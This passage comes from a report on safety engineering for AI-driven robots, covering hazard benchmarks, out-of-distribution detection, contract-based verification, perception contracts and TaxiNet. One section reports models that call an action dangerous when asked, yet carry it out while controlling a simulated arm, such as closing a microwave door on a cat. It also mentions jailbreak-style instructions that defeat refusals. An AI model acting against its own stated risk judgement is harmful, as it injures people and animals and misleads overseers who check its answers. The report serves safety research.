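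Zhang and colleagues also ran a trained model on a real two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles in a pick-up task much as it had in simulation. They published videos but no counts of the outcomes. On this robot, a separate vision model turned the camera images into object positions, so the result depended on a component that the simulated scores don't cover.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that the Lagrange method trades safety against reward in every state, which tends to leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. They train a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid harm from its current state. Training pursues reward in states where it can, and teaches recovery near the boundary of those states. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by a further 57 percent on average compared with the method of Zhang and colleagues, and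 raised the success rate by 13 points. However, the second network learns from safety scores assigned by a vision-language model, so a hazard that this model overlooks will probably go unpenalised. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trial and error into a learned video model that predicts collisions, so errors in that model can also affect training. Other methods, such as *VLSA* (2025), leave the robot's model unchanged and add an external safety layer.

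Models trained without such methods could be much safer. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs against limits on contact force, tilting, slipping and similar problems. Fifteen models completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks, yet broke at least one limit in 18 to 28 percent of runs. Some violations are minor, since pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres counts as one. Retraining one model on the benchmark's safety labels raised its share of violation-free runs from 85.0 to 90.8 percent. The scenes contained no people, so these figures don't measure how often the models would hit someone.

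### Judging whether a request is dangerous

Constrained training works only when a simulator can count the robot's unsafe acts. For a hazard like a hot pan, developers would rather rely on the model's general knowledge of what burns children. They would either give the model written rules or train it to reason about such situations.

Google DeepMind researchers used their first ASIMOV benchmark to test sets of written rules, which they call robot constitutions. They generated rules automatically from real-world data, then amended them automatically because simple rules are often too broad. For instance, a ban on handing sharp objects to people would stop a robot from passing a knife to a chef. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements agreed with people's in 84.3 percent of cases, a higher rate than with human-written rules or no rules.

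*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, based partly on injury reports from US hospitals. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 generated images, each paired with a physical limit such as the robot's maximum load. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity and judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk.

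| Task | Material | Result for leading models in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury | Text | 92.3% correct, average of three models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | Text | 74% correct at best |
| Rate the severity after the action | Text | 66% correct at best |
| Find the last moment to intervene | Video | Within half a second in 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Images | 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the limit |

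The results get worse as the tasks come closer to what a robot has to do. On timing, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers more than a metre in that time. Smaller models, which are more likely to run on board a robot, generally scored lower.

Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 further examples, in which the reasoning listed every object and checked it against the limit. They also penalised answers that broke the limit. This training reduced violations considerably, and the resulting model had the lowest violation rate of any they compared. They hope that closing the remaining gaps will let such systems meet standards like IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, but a benchmark of this size couldn't demonstrate that. A perfect score on its 319 scenarios would rule out only error rates above about 1 percent,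 with 95 percent confidence, and the scenarios test answers to questions, with no robot involved.

*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that DeepMind's newer robotics models recognised injury risks more accurately than the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6 percent in text and 10 percent in video. In July 2026, DeepMind added a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to the robot's functions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

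DeepMind has also tested this kind of judgement on a robot. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. They don't say how many times they tried this or how often it failed. Parada calls such a stop a key requirement in the safety standards for collaborative robots. But Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, and the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its stopping feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The extra stops can be useful to a manufacturer, who still needs the scanner and the stop circuit.

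The most informative recent results compare what models say about risk with what they do. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, had twelve vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, control a simulated arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. None of the hazardous tasks could be completed safely, so the models should have refused. When asked only whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve models said yes for more than 87 percent of the instructions. When controlling the arm, only two refused in more than 70 percent of runs. In about half of the harmful runs, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

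In one scene, a cat is in the path of a microwave door. When asked about the risk, GPT-6 Astra answered that closing the door was dangerous. When it controlled the robot arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat. The model would have passed a question-and-answer test, and even a check of its plan would have shown that it intended to protect the cat.

The researchers tested the models under less than ideal conditions, with reasoning effort set to low and no mention of safety in the instructions about the robot. A developer who tells the model to look for hazards first might see fewer harmful runs. The training data for the vision-language-action models in the same study contain no refusals, which is a more basic problem. These models almost never declined, and they caused little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks. After Chang and colleagues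 fine-tuned three of them on harmless demonstrations, those three completed more of the safe tasks but also caused more harm. A low harm score is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the model can also do the tasks.

Evidence from real robots is scarcer. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes tests in which a frontier model directly controlled a robot's gripper. Researchers had to halt the tests after unsafe actions damaged hardware. *LEASH* (2026) addresses such risks with a safety layer outside the model. Text instructions can also get a model to do things it would otherwise refuse, so a good refusal rate on ordinary requests doesn't show how the robot will respond to someone who wants to misuse it.

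### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A person detector gives an answer for every image, including images of things absent from its training data. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag these images. It scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review these techniques from the viewpoint of safety engineers. Their example is a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the training data. A simple comparison with that data won't reveal this failure, because the sign looks familiar.

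Inputs can also become unfamiliar over time. If the operator turns off half the warehouse's lights, people look darker but are still people. In the review's notation, the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes while the correct labels *p*(*y*|*x*) stay the same, which is called a covariate shift. If the operator brings in a type of vehicle that the detector has no category for, the set of labels changes, which is called a semantic shift.

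Some methods flag an image as unfamiliar when even the detector's most probable answer has a low probability. Others measure how far the image is from the training data, or train a network to reconstruct familiar images and flag those it reconstructs badly. Developers can build this check into the detector, which is efficient but makes the check's performance depend on the detector's. They can also wrap a separate algorithm around the detector, which makes the check more independent. Hodge and colleagues note that such wrappers are often specific to one model, so retraining the detector may mean redoing the wrapper.

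An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can miss an unfamiliar input or raise a false alarm over a familiar one. Lowering its threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so neither rate is very informative on its own. Hodge and colleagues recommend requiring a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

A mechanism for detecting unfamiliar images can have good error rates and still raise too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose the picking robot's camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one in 1,000 is unfamiliar. A mechanism that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar ones would raise about 34 correct alarms and 360 false ones an hour. If every alarm stopped the robot, it would stop about every nine seconds, and the operator would soon raise the alarm threshold or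 switch the mechanism off.

However, the potential benefit is large. For example, the person detector misses people entirely in 1 percent of encounters, while the requirement allows one miss in 2,000. If an alarm slows the robot in 95 percent of those encounters, the remaining misses occur in 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ of all encounters, which just meets the requirement. But the alarm has to achieve that 95 percent for the people the detector misses. Good results on images of fog or strange objects don't show that it will, and both algorithms may fail to flag a kneeling worker in a familiar aisle as unusual.

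In Hodge and colleagues' view, detecting unfamiliar inputs supports a safety argument mainly by helping to keep its assumptions true. In a complex environment it is hard to tell when the robot has left its operating domain. An alarm during operation can reveal this, and a log of alarms can show that the evidence behind the original claim no longer fits the site. Before deployment, developers can use the same techniques to look for gaps in the training data, generate examples near the edge of the domain and find wrongly labelled pictures. The review also cites a comparison of 20 detection algorithms, which performed clearly worse overall when their training data contained wrong labels. Many could not tell an unfamiliar input from a familiar one that the model had misclassified.

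The review also treats the alarm as an architectural issue, since the robot has to respond to it, such as by calling a person or switching to a simpler mode. If the kitchen robot meets something unfamiliar while holding a hot pan next to a child, standing still may not be safe, so its designers have to decide beforehand where it should put the pan.

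## Combining component guarantees through contracts

Contract-based design is a method for writing down how a robot's parts depend on each other and proving that they fit together. For example, an alarm about an unfamiliar image protects people only if the part that receives it slows the robot in time. If every part keeps its contract and the contracts fit together, the robot meets its safety goal. This is the most exact form of the claim that safe parts can make a safe whole. It lets engineers check the parts one at a time instead of analysing the complete robot in a single calculation.

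### Assumptions and guarantees

A component's contract states an assumption about the component's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. The component meets the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. Suppose a brake's contract assumes loads of up to 50 kilograms. If the robot carries 80 kilograms and stops late, the brake has still met its contract.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, state the basic rule for combining parts. They write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. The rule is:

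if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

The symbol ∥ means that the two components run together, and "true" means there is no assumption. In the warehouse, M₁ could be the controller and the robot's mechanics, and M₂ the person detector. If the robot always stops in time when it receives accurate distances, and the detector always supplies them, then the combined system always stops in time.

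The conclusion holds only if every assumption is discharged, meaning that something ensures it is true. This can be another part's guarantee or a fact about the environment, such as a light level the site manager has measured. If nothing keeps the load under 50 kilograms, the argument has a gap, however thoroughly each supplier has tested its own part. Unless every assumption is discharged, parts that are each safe alone can provably be unsafe together.

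Engineers also have to watch for circular arguments. Suppose the detector's distances are accurate provided that the robot turns slowly, and the controller turns the robot slowly provided that the distances are accurate. If the robot turns quickly while the detector reports wrong distances, neither component violates its contract, because both assumptions are false. One remedy is to let each component rely only on what the other did in earlier steps, and to show separately that the first step is safe. A simpler remedy is to drop one of the conditions, for instance by having the controller limit the turning speed whatever distances it receives.

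Engineers can also use contracts to decide when one part can replace another. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, use the standard definition, in which a contract (A₁, G₁) refines a contract (A₂, G₂) if A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂. The assumptions A and guarantees G are sets of possible behaviours, so the new part has to work in every situation the old contract covered and guarantee at least as much. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that developers who update a learned component may not need to verify the whole system again if the new version meets the same contracts and interface requirements. A manufacturer would then know which test results still hold after retraining, as long as the contract covers everything that matters.

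### The distance needed to stop

It is easy to leave something out. Suppose that the picking robot's person detector, and not its scanner, has to trigger the stop, and that the robot must be standing still before a person walking straight towards it can touch it. The distance between them when the person comes into the detector's range must then be at least:

S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + vᵣ²/(2a)

The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes, the second is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and the third is its braking distance. The person walks at vₕ = 1.6 m/s and the robot drives at vᵣ = 1.5 m/s. The robot reacts in tᵣ = 0.4 s, then brakes at a = 1.5 m/s² and stops after another tₛ = 1.0 s. This gives S = 2.24 + 0.60 + 0.75 = 3.59 metres.

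| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector | The lights are on and nothing blocks the view | Reports every person within 4 m, in at most 0.3 s |
| Controller | The detector's reports arrive | Keeps to 1.5 m/s and orders a stop within 0.1 s of a report |
| Brakes | The load is at most 50 kg and the floor is dry | Slow the robot by at least 1.5 m/s² |

These contracts are enough if people walk no faster than 1.6 m/s, because the detector's 4 metres exceed the 3.59 metres that the robot needs.

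Now the manufacturer installs a more accurate detector, which misses fewer people but takes 0.7 seconds per report. The reaction time doubles to 0.8 seconds, and S grows to 2.88 + 1.20 + 0.75 = 4.83 metres. If the detector still has a range of 4 metres, the robot will be moving at about 0.65 m/s when it meets the person. The new detector has made the robot unsafe, and testing its accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

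The new detector would have met a contract that only required it to report every person within 4 metres. Because the old contract also includes a time limit, the integrator can see before installation that the new detector does not refine it. The integrator could then ask for a range of 4.83 metres, or lower the robot's top speed to 1.2 m/s, at which it needs exactly 4 metres.

The brakes' assumption needs attention too. If a heavy load reduces the braking to 1.0 m/s², S rises to 4.77 metres even with the old detector. The task planner decides what the robot picks up, so its contract must include a weight limit. Whoever specifies a planner might well regard weight as a logistics issue and leave it out.

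### Contracts for modular robot software

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs, or nodes, exchange messages. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, give each important node a contract in first-order logic. If *i* is a node's input and *o* its output, the contract has the form:

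for all *i* and *o*: A(*i*) ⇒ ◇G(*o*)

If the guarantee of each node in a chain implies the assumption of the next, then a valid input to the first node eventually (written ◇) leads to a valid output from the last. Further rules cover nodes whose outputs branch, merge or loop back. The method excludes contracts that depend on each other in a circle.

Engineers verify each component by whatever method suits it. They might check every possible state of a decision-making program but test a vision network on images. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) discusses attaching a level of confidence to each component's verification. This makes sense because a proof and a set of test images are not equally convincing.

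Luckcuck and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store and has to return to the entrance if the radiation is too high. They merged well-tested nodes, such as the standard path-planning library, into larger blocks and did not verify the internals. This keeps the analysis manageable, but it means accepting some assumptions on the nodes' reputation instead of verifying them.

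"Eventually" is too weak for the picking robot. A detector that takes 0.7 seconds, or even a minute, still reports the person eventually, so the slower model would have satisfied these rules. Luckcuck and colleagues allow engineers to replace the word with specific deadlines later in development, and engineers would have to do so for a robot that works near people.

A software tool turns the contracts into monitors that check the nodes' messages while the robot runs. At present, the monitors check only the guarantees, not the assumptions. If an assumption about the environment fails, for example because the lights go out, a monitor may flag the resulting bad output without identifying the cause. Monitors of this kind also cannot check some guarantees, because a message that gives a person's distance as 5 metres doesn't show that she is actually 3 metres away.

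### What neighbouring parts need

Engineers most easily forget the assumptions that other components make about the one they are building. Damera and colleagues studied this with a simulated warehouse robot that drives 12 metres to a dock and must stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker whose path it crosses. The perception, localisation and drive components were fixed, and a language model had to supply the controller, which sets the speed and turning rate.

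The fixed parts' guarantees hold only if the robot turns slowly. While a person is in view, perception is accurate only at turning speeds up to 0.8 radians per second, because the camera image and the laser scan no longer line up in a faster turn. When the robot is at rest, localisation is accurate only if the robot turned at no more than 1.0 radian per second just before stopping. A task description such as "reach the dock and keep 0.40 metres from people" includes neither limit.

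Damera and colleagues therefore compute the missing part's contract with an operation called the quotient, which gives the least demanding contract that still ensures the whole system meets its goal. Under this contract, the missing part may assume that the environment behaves as specified and that the fixed parts satisfy their contracts. It must guarantee the system's goal and every assumption of the fixed parts, including the turning limits.

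The engineers then restate the result in terms of what the controller can observe. A report of the worker's position may be 0.40 seconds old and may overstate her distance by 0.30 metres, and both she and the robot may have moved since. By their formula, a controller driving the robot at the top speed of 0.5 m/s must keep a reported clearance of about 1.64 metres to guarantee a true clearance of 0.40 metres.

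The researchers tested this on a set of 384 ready-made controllers. Only 12 met the derived requirement, and all 12 stayed safe in simulations where the fixed parts performed as badly as their contracts allow. When the requirement covered only the mission and the tests used idealised stand-ins for the fixed parts, 112 controllers passed, but 88 of them were unsafe under the worst permitted conditions. The tests missed these failures because the idealised stand-ins report exact positions without delay, however fast the robot turns.

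Ordinary trials of the assembled robot did not expose the problem either. One of the 88 unsafe controllers kept the worker safe in all 30 standard runs of the full simulation. The researchers then searched for a setting in which the fixed parts worked near the limits of their contracts. There, the same controller let the robot come too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once to within 0.14 metres. Another controller turned the robot too fast before docking, and in all nine of its runs the robot reported success while standing 0.26 metres from the dock.

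These results support the contracts more than the language model, which is fairly small at 27 billion parameters. The model made six attempts to write each type of controller, but none of its code passed the tests, so it chose from the menu instead. It also chose a safe controller when the researchers described the system's goal and the fixed parts' limits in ordinary language. It made that choice only once, but the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from listing what the neighbouring components require, however the list is produced.

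The algebra is most useful when a neighbouring component changes. In one variant, the researchers let perception reports be up to 0.80 seconds old, twice the original limit. They recomputed the requirement and found that none of the 288 controllers on the menu that keep no memory of earlier steps met it.

### Perception contracts

The contract for the warehouse's detector requires it to report every person within 4 metres, but nobody can prove that a neural network will do this. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed perception contracts to deal with this problem. A perception contract describes how wrong the network can be in each situation without endangering the system, and a separate step checks whether the network stays within those bounds.

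Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define such a contract as a map M that assigns to each true state *x* a set M(*x*) of permitted readings. Let *h*(*x*, *e*) be the network's reading in state *x* under environmental conditions *e*, such as fog. The controller *g* turns a reading into a command, and *f* gives the next state. R is a set of safe states within which a suitable controller can keep the system. The contract has two conditions:

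- Conformance: *h*(*x*, *e*) lies in M(*x*) for every *x* in R and every *e* in the stated range.
- Correctness: *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) lies in R for every *x* in R and every reading *y* in M(*x*).

For the picking robot with the original detector, M could permit any reading up to 0.4 metres above the true distance. A controller that stops at a reading of 4 metres would then stop by the time the person is 3.6 metres away, just over the 3.59 metres it needs. M could also permit readings far below the true distance, since these only make the robot stop early.

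Engineers can often prove correctness, because it concerns only the controller and the mechanics, but they have only data as evidence of conformance, which concerns the network. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used data to narrow down the conditions under which an aircraft can land by camera and a drone can fly through a series of gates. Their method can also identify conditions, such as a low sun, that might make the system unsafe.

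The robot has no access to its true state while it operates, so it can't look up M(*x*). Miao and colleagues reverse the contract. A second network uses the reading to estimate which true states are possible, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of them were the true one. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) takes a similar approach and maps each reading to its possible error.

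Miao and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated car following another car, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe, but with real vision networks, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, all in bad weather. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened those trips by 2.8 percent on average. In the other 12, the true state fell outside the set that the second network estimated, so the conformance condition was not met and the safety theorem did not apply.

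The estimated set contained the true state in 91.2 percent of the test data. That is good for a learned model, but the theorem requires 100 percent. At ten images a second, the set would miss the true state nearly once a second if the misses were spread evenly. Most of these misses would be harmless, but the theorem provides no way to identify which ones.

### TaxiNet: replacing a network by its error rates

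The most thoroughly studied example is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

In their study of assumptions, Păsăreanu and colleagues removed the camera and the network from the analysis and asked what the rest of the system needs from those components. Their model of the controller and the aircraft was safe when the estimates were perfect. They then used an algorithm to compute the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that still keeps the aircraft safe.

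That condition permits some errors. If the aircraft is well to one side and pointing further outwards, the network may wrongly place it near the centre line or wrongly report that it is pointing straight ahead, but not both at once. The assumption is also compact, with 301 states in the most detailed version, compared with 92,709 in the model of the controller and aircraft.

The second premise of the rule is that the camera and network always satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of this infeasible, because nobody can model the network, the camera and the weather precisely enough. They instead use a monitor that aborts when the network's outputs violate the assumption. In their model, the monitored aircraft never broke either safety limit, but the probability of an abort approached 1 the longer it taxied. That probability rose more slowly with a more accurate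 network. Aborts are tolerable on a taxiway because an aircraft can usually stop there, but stopping would not help during a landing.

The other approach is to allow for the network's errors and measure how often they occur. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted its answers for each true position and angle. The aircraft was pointing straight ahead in 7,035 of the images. The network classified 67.5 percent of these correctly, but classified 30.4 percent as turned to the left and 2.1 percent as turned to the right. They then replaced the camera and the network with these probabilities and used a program called PRISM to calculate how likely the complete loop was to reach an unsafe state.

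Readers can calculate the first steps by hand from the published figures. An aircraft on the centre line pointing straight ahead has a 27 percent chance of receiving a mistaken command to turn right, mostly because the network's output wrongly indicates that it is pointing left. After that turn, it has a 3.7 percent chance of receiving another command to turn right, which takes it past the limit. The chance of turning too far within two commands is therefore about 1 percent. The model is crude because it has only a few positions and angles, and each command moves the aircraft a whole step between them, but it connects an error rate per image to a hazard.

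The analysis also showed that a guard lowered the calculated risk to the aircraft by rejecting images on which the network's internal activity resembled past mistakes. The guard let through 82.1 percent of the images, and on these the network judged the angle correctly 76 percent of the time, up from 70 percent.

The results depend on the strong assumptions that the mix of images stays the same over time and that the test images are independent samples from that mix. The model also treats errors in consecutive images as unrelated, as Pai's formula for No Entry signs does. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but only for runs of up to four steps, because the calculation took more than two hours for longer runs.

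In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption about a fixed mix by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet judged the angle correctly in 91.25 percent of the bright images but only 53.87 percent of the dark ones. For an aircraft that most likely started centred and straight, the worst-case probability of an unsafe state over 40 steps was 3.0 percent in bright light and 55.1 percent in the dark. The same calculation with all the images pooled gave 30.7 percent, which is about ten times too high for bright light and far too low for the dark.

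### Guarantees with probabilities

The simple rule for combining contracts no longer works as it stands when a guarantee holds only with some probability. If a stop needs both the detector and the brakes, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are related. If either of two protections would be enough, engineers can multiply the failure probabilities only when the failures are independent. Multiplying gave the earlier joint failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a detector that misses 1 encounter in 2,000 and a scanner that fails 1 time in 1,000. Without independence, the two guarantees show only that the joint rate is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴, a limit a thousand times higher.

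Risk also accumulates over time. Watson and colleagues prove that if one stage of a journey fails with probability at most ε and the next with probability at most ε′, the two together fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′). This holds only if the system ends the first stage in a condition that the second stage's guarantee covers. For *k* stages that each fail with probability at most ε, the bound is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. A robot that is allowed to fail in one aisle crossing in 1,000 could therefore have a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in 1,000 crossings.

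A component can score well on a contract simply because the contract's assumption rarely holds. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, measures the probability that a run satisfies "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds". A run in which the assumption is false counts as a success. Suppose a detector's contract covers only good light, and the warehouse is dim during 99 percent of the runs. The detector would score at least 99 percent even if it missed everyone in good light. An assessor should therefore also check how often the assumption held, and how often the detector kept its guarantee in those runs.

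The controller also influences what the camera records, which creates a feedback effect. If a new controller takes corners faster, the detector receives more blurred images, and the error rate measured on earlier drives no longer applies. The detector's contract can cover this only if its developers thought to include a limit on turning speed.

### Planners without a checkable specification

Language models can work under contracts that concern the order of their actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents a system that monitors an AI agent's calls to software tools. In one example, an agent may issue refunds only within an authorised limit, on the assumption that another service supplies valid authorisation. A contract can also require that a certain response eventually follows a certain trigger. For the picking robot, engineers could require that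 the planner never order a box released before a sensor has confirmed that the area below is clear.

Designers can't write "never pack things that are dangerous together" as a checkable contract, because no sensor measures danger and no formula defines it. They can list forbidden pairs, such as bleach and ammonia, and check every order against the list. Safety for those pairs then no longer depends on the planner's knowledge of chemistry, but the contract guarantees nothing about other pairs, for which safety still depends on the model's knowledge.

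Even a precise contract can fail if two components use a word differently. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that contracts are insufficient when the interface between components does not preserve the meaning the contracts depend on. Suppose the planner reports that "bay 6 is clear" when no boxes are left there, but the controller's contract permits full speed in a clear bay on the assumption that nobody is in it. A program that compares the wording of the two contracts will find that the guarantee matches the assumption, even though the robot could enter the bay at full speed while someone is there.

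Some components also continue to learn after delivery. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026) therefore requires a contract to hold throughout the learning process, not only for one fixed version of the component. Developers who retrain a model occasionally can at least repeat the checks before each release. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, automates part of this by attaching machine-readable safety claims to AI components, combining them by fixed rules and blocking any release that breaks a set policy. Zhao's case study is a document-retrieval system, where a claim might be a robustness score. A planner that handles heavy boxes above people's heads would also need claims about what its instructions mean, and nobody has yet worked out how to write those claims down in full.

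## How sound components can form an unsafe system

A contract protects people only if engineers have written down the dependencies that affect safety. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that many accidents come from dependencies nobody wrote down, even when every part meets its specification. If she is right, perfecting every part of a robot would not guarantee that the robot is safe.

### Safety as an emergent property

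Leveson describes safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and arises from how the parts interact with each other and their surroundings. Unlike a gearbox's weight, its safety depends on what it drives and who is nearby.

Suppose the picking robot has to turn into the nearest bay when someone walks towards it, to let them past. The site also trains workers to step into the nearest bay when a robot approaches. Either rule works if the other party keeps going. But when a worker and the robot meet, both head for the same bay, and only the scanner's stop can prevent an injury. The detector, the controller and the brakes are all working, and the worker has followed her training.

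An engineer who read only the robot's specification could not find this problem, because half of it is in a training leaflet. *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, says that missing or wrong requirements are among the most common causes of unsafe behaviour, though it gives no figures. It also argues that methods which start from a list of component failures become unmanageable in complex systems, because the effect of a failure depends on what the machine is doing and what is around it. A robot with 200 possible failures and 50 operating situations would give engineers 10,000 cases to examine.

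Leveson counts the people who run a system as part of it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her lessons to AI, using the 2018 and 2019 crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Faulty sensors and badly designed automation could explain the crashes, but the US House of Representatives also found financial pressure to compete with Airbus, wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, concealment inside Boeing and too much influence by Boeing over its regulator. Dobbe adds that systems tend to become riskier as such pressures weaken their defences, so a design that was safe on delivery may not stay safe.

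Leveson's view that safety is "emergent" still allows it to be analysed, and her hazard analysis method, STPA, produces requirements for individual components. If the robot's specification included the requirement "enter a bay only after checking that nobody is in it or stepping into it", a robot that met the specification would be safe in this respect. She argues that engineers have to study the robot and the workers together to discover that they need this requirement.

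### Spera's proof

In March 2026, Cosimo Spera of the software company Minerva CQ published a short proof of a related claim. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents a system as a set of capabilities, with rules for what they make possible together. The smallest example has two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden outcome *f*, and one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together enable *f*

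Let cl(A) be everything a system can reach if it starts with the capabilities in A and applies the rules until nothing new appears. A system is safe if cl(A) does not contain *f*. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

For the picking robot, u₁ could be the ability to lift a heavy box above the aisle and u₂ the ability to open the gripper on command. A robot with only one of these abilities can't drop a box on anyone from above, but a robot with both can.

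The proof depends on rules that require more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, then anything the combined system could reach, one of its parts could already reach alone, and joining two safe parts would always be safe. Spera shows that a single rule with two conditions is enough for two safe parts to form an unsafe system.

Spera grants that the mathematics is not new. Logicians know the same pattern from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have long studied how attackers combine permissions that are harmless on their own. He says his new contribution is to apply this mathematics to AI systems built from modules and to derive tools for auditing them.

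Spera examined 900 records of software tasks that used several tools and found at least one joint dependency in 383 of them, or 42.6 percent (47.4 percent in one dataset and 36.5 percent in the other). An automatic rule identified the dependencies in the first dataset, and two people who checked a tenth of the records mostly agreed with each other. Spera acknowledges that the rule might overcount or undercount dependencies, and he has not yet run a planned replication on two more datasets.

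None of the records came from robots, and a joint dependency is not necessarily a hazard. For example, a travel program that needs both a confirmed flight and a confirmed hotel before it can issue an itinerary has a harmless joint dependency. The figure shows that the structure in the proof is common in such software, but not how often it is dangerous.

Spera's framework can represent parts that cause harm together, but it has no direct way to represent a part that prevents harm. This limitation matters more for robots than for software tools. In the framework, extra capabilities can only make more outcomes reachable, so any subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe. This is wrong for a robot with a stop circuit, because removing the circuit makes the robot more dangerous.

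### The reply from contract-based design

Spera proves that parts that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Engineers can accept this and still use contracts, because every guarantee in a contract comes with assumptions about the neighbouring parts. In the box example, the lifting arm's contract would assume that the gripper stays closed while a load is above the aisle. If the gripper's contract doesn't guarantee this, the check fails before anyone builds the robot.

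Spera distinguishes contracts, which verify a fixed arrangement of parts against a property chosen in advance, from his method, which works out everything that a growing collection of capabilities could reach. That is useful for software agents that acquire new tools while they run. However, his remedy supports the engineer's reply because, like contracts, it checks the parts against a model of their interaction. Under one of his theorems, a combination of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when it contains one of the smallest dangerous sets of capabilities, so an auditor can compare the combination with a list of those sets.

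Checking a given set of capabilities is fairly easy. Spera's algorithm finds everything the set can reach, and its running time is proportional to the size of the rules. An auditor can also recognise a smallest dangerous set by running the algorithm on the set, then again with each capability removed in turn, so Spera's claim that this problem is computationally intractable in general appears to be mistaken. Listing all such sets can take very long, because there may be enormously many.

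Knowing the rules is the difficult part. Spera's audit and a contract check both depend on someone having already written down that u₁ and u₂ together enable *f*. Accident investigations can show whether the people involved knew the relevant rule and what they did about it.

### The robot and the safety pole

In 1984, an industrial robot fatally injured an operator at a die-casting plant in Michigan. The accident involved no AI. The robot took castings out of a machine, cooled them in a tank and put them into a trimming press. The operator entered its working area, apparently to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated the accident and described it in its alert *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*.

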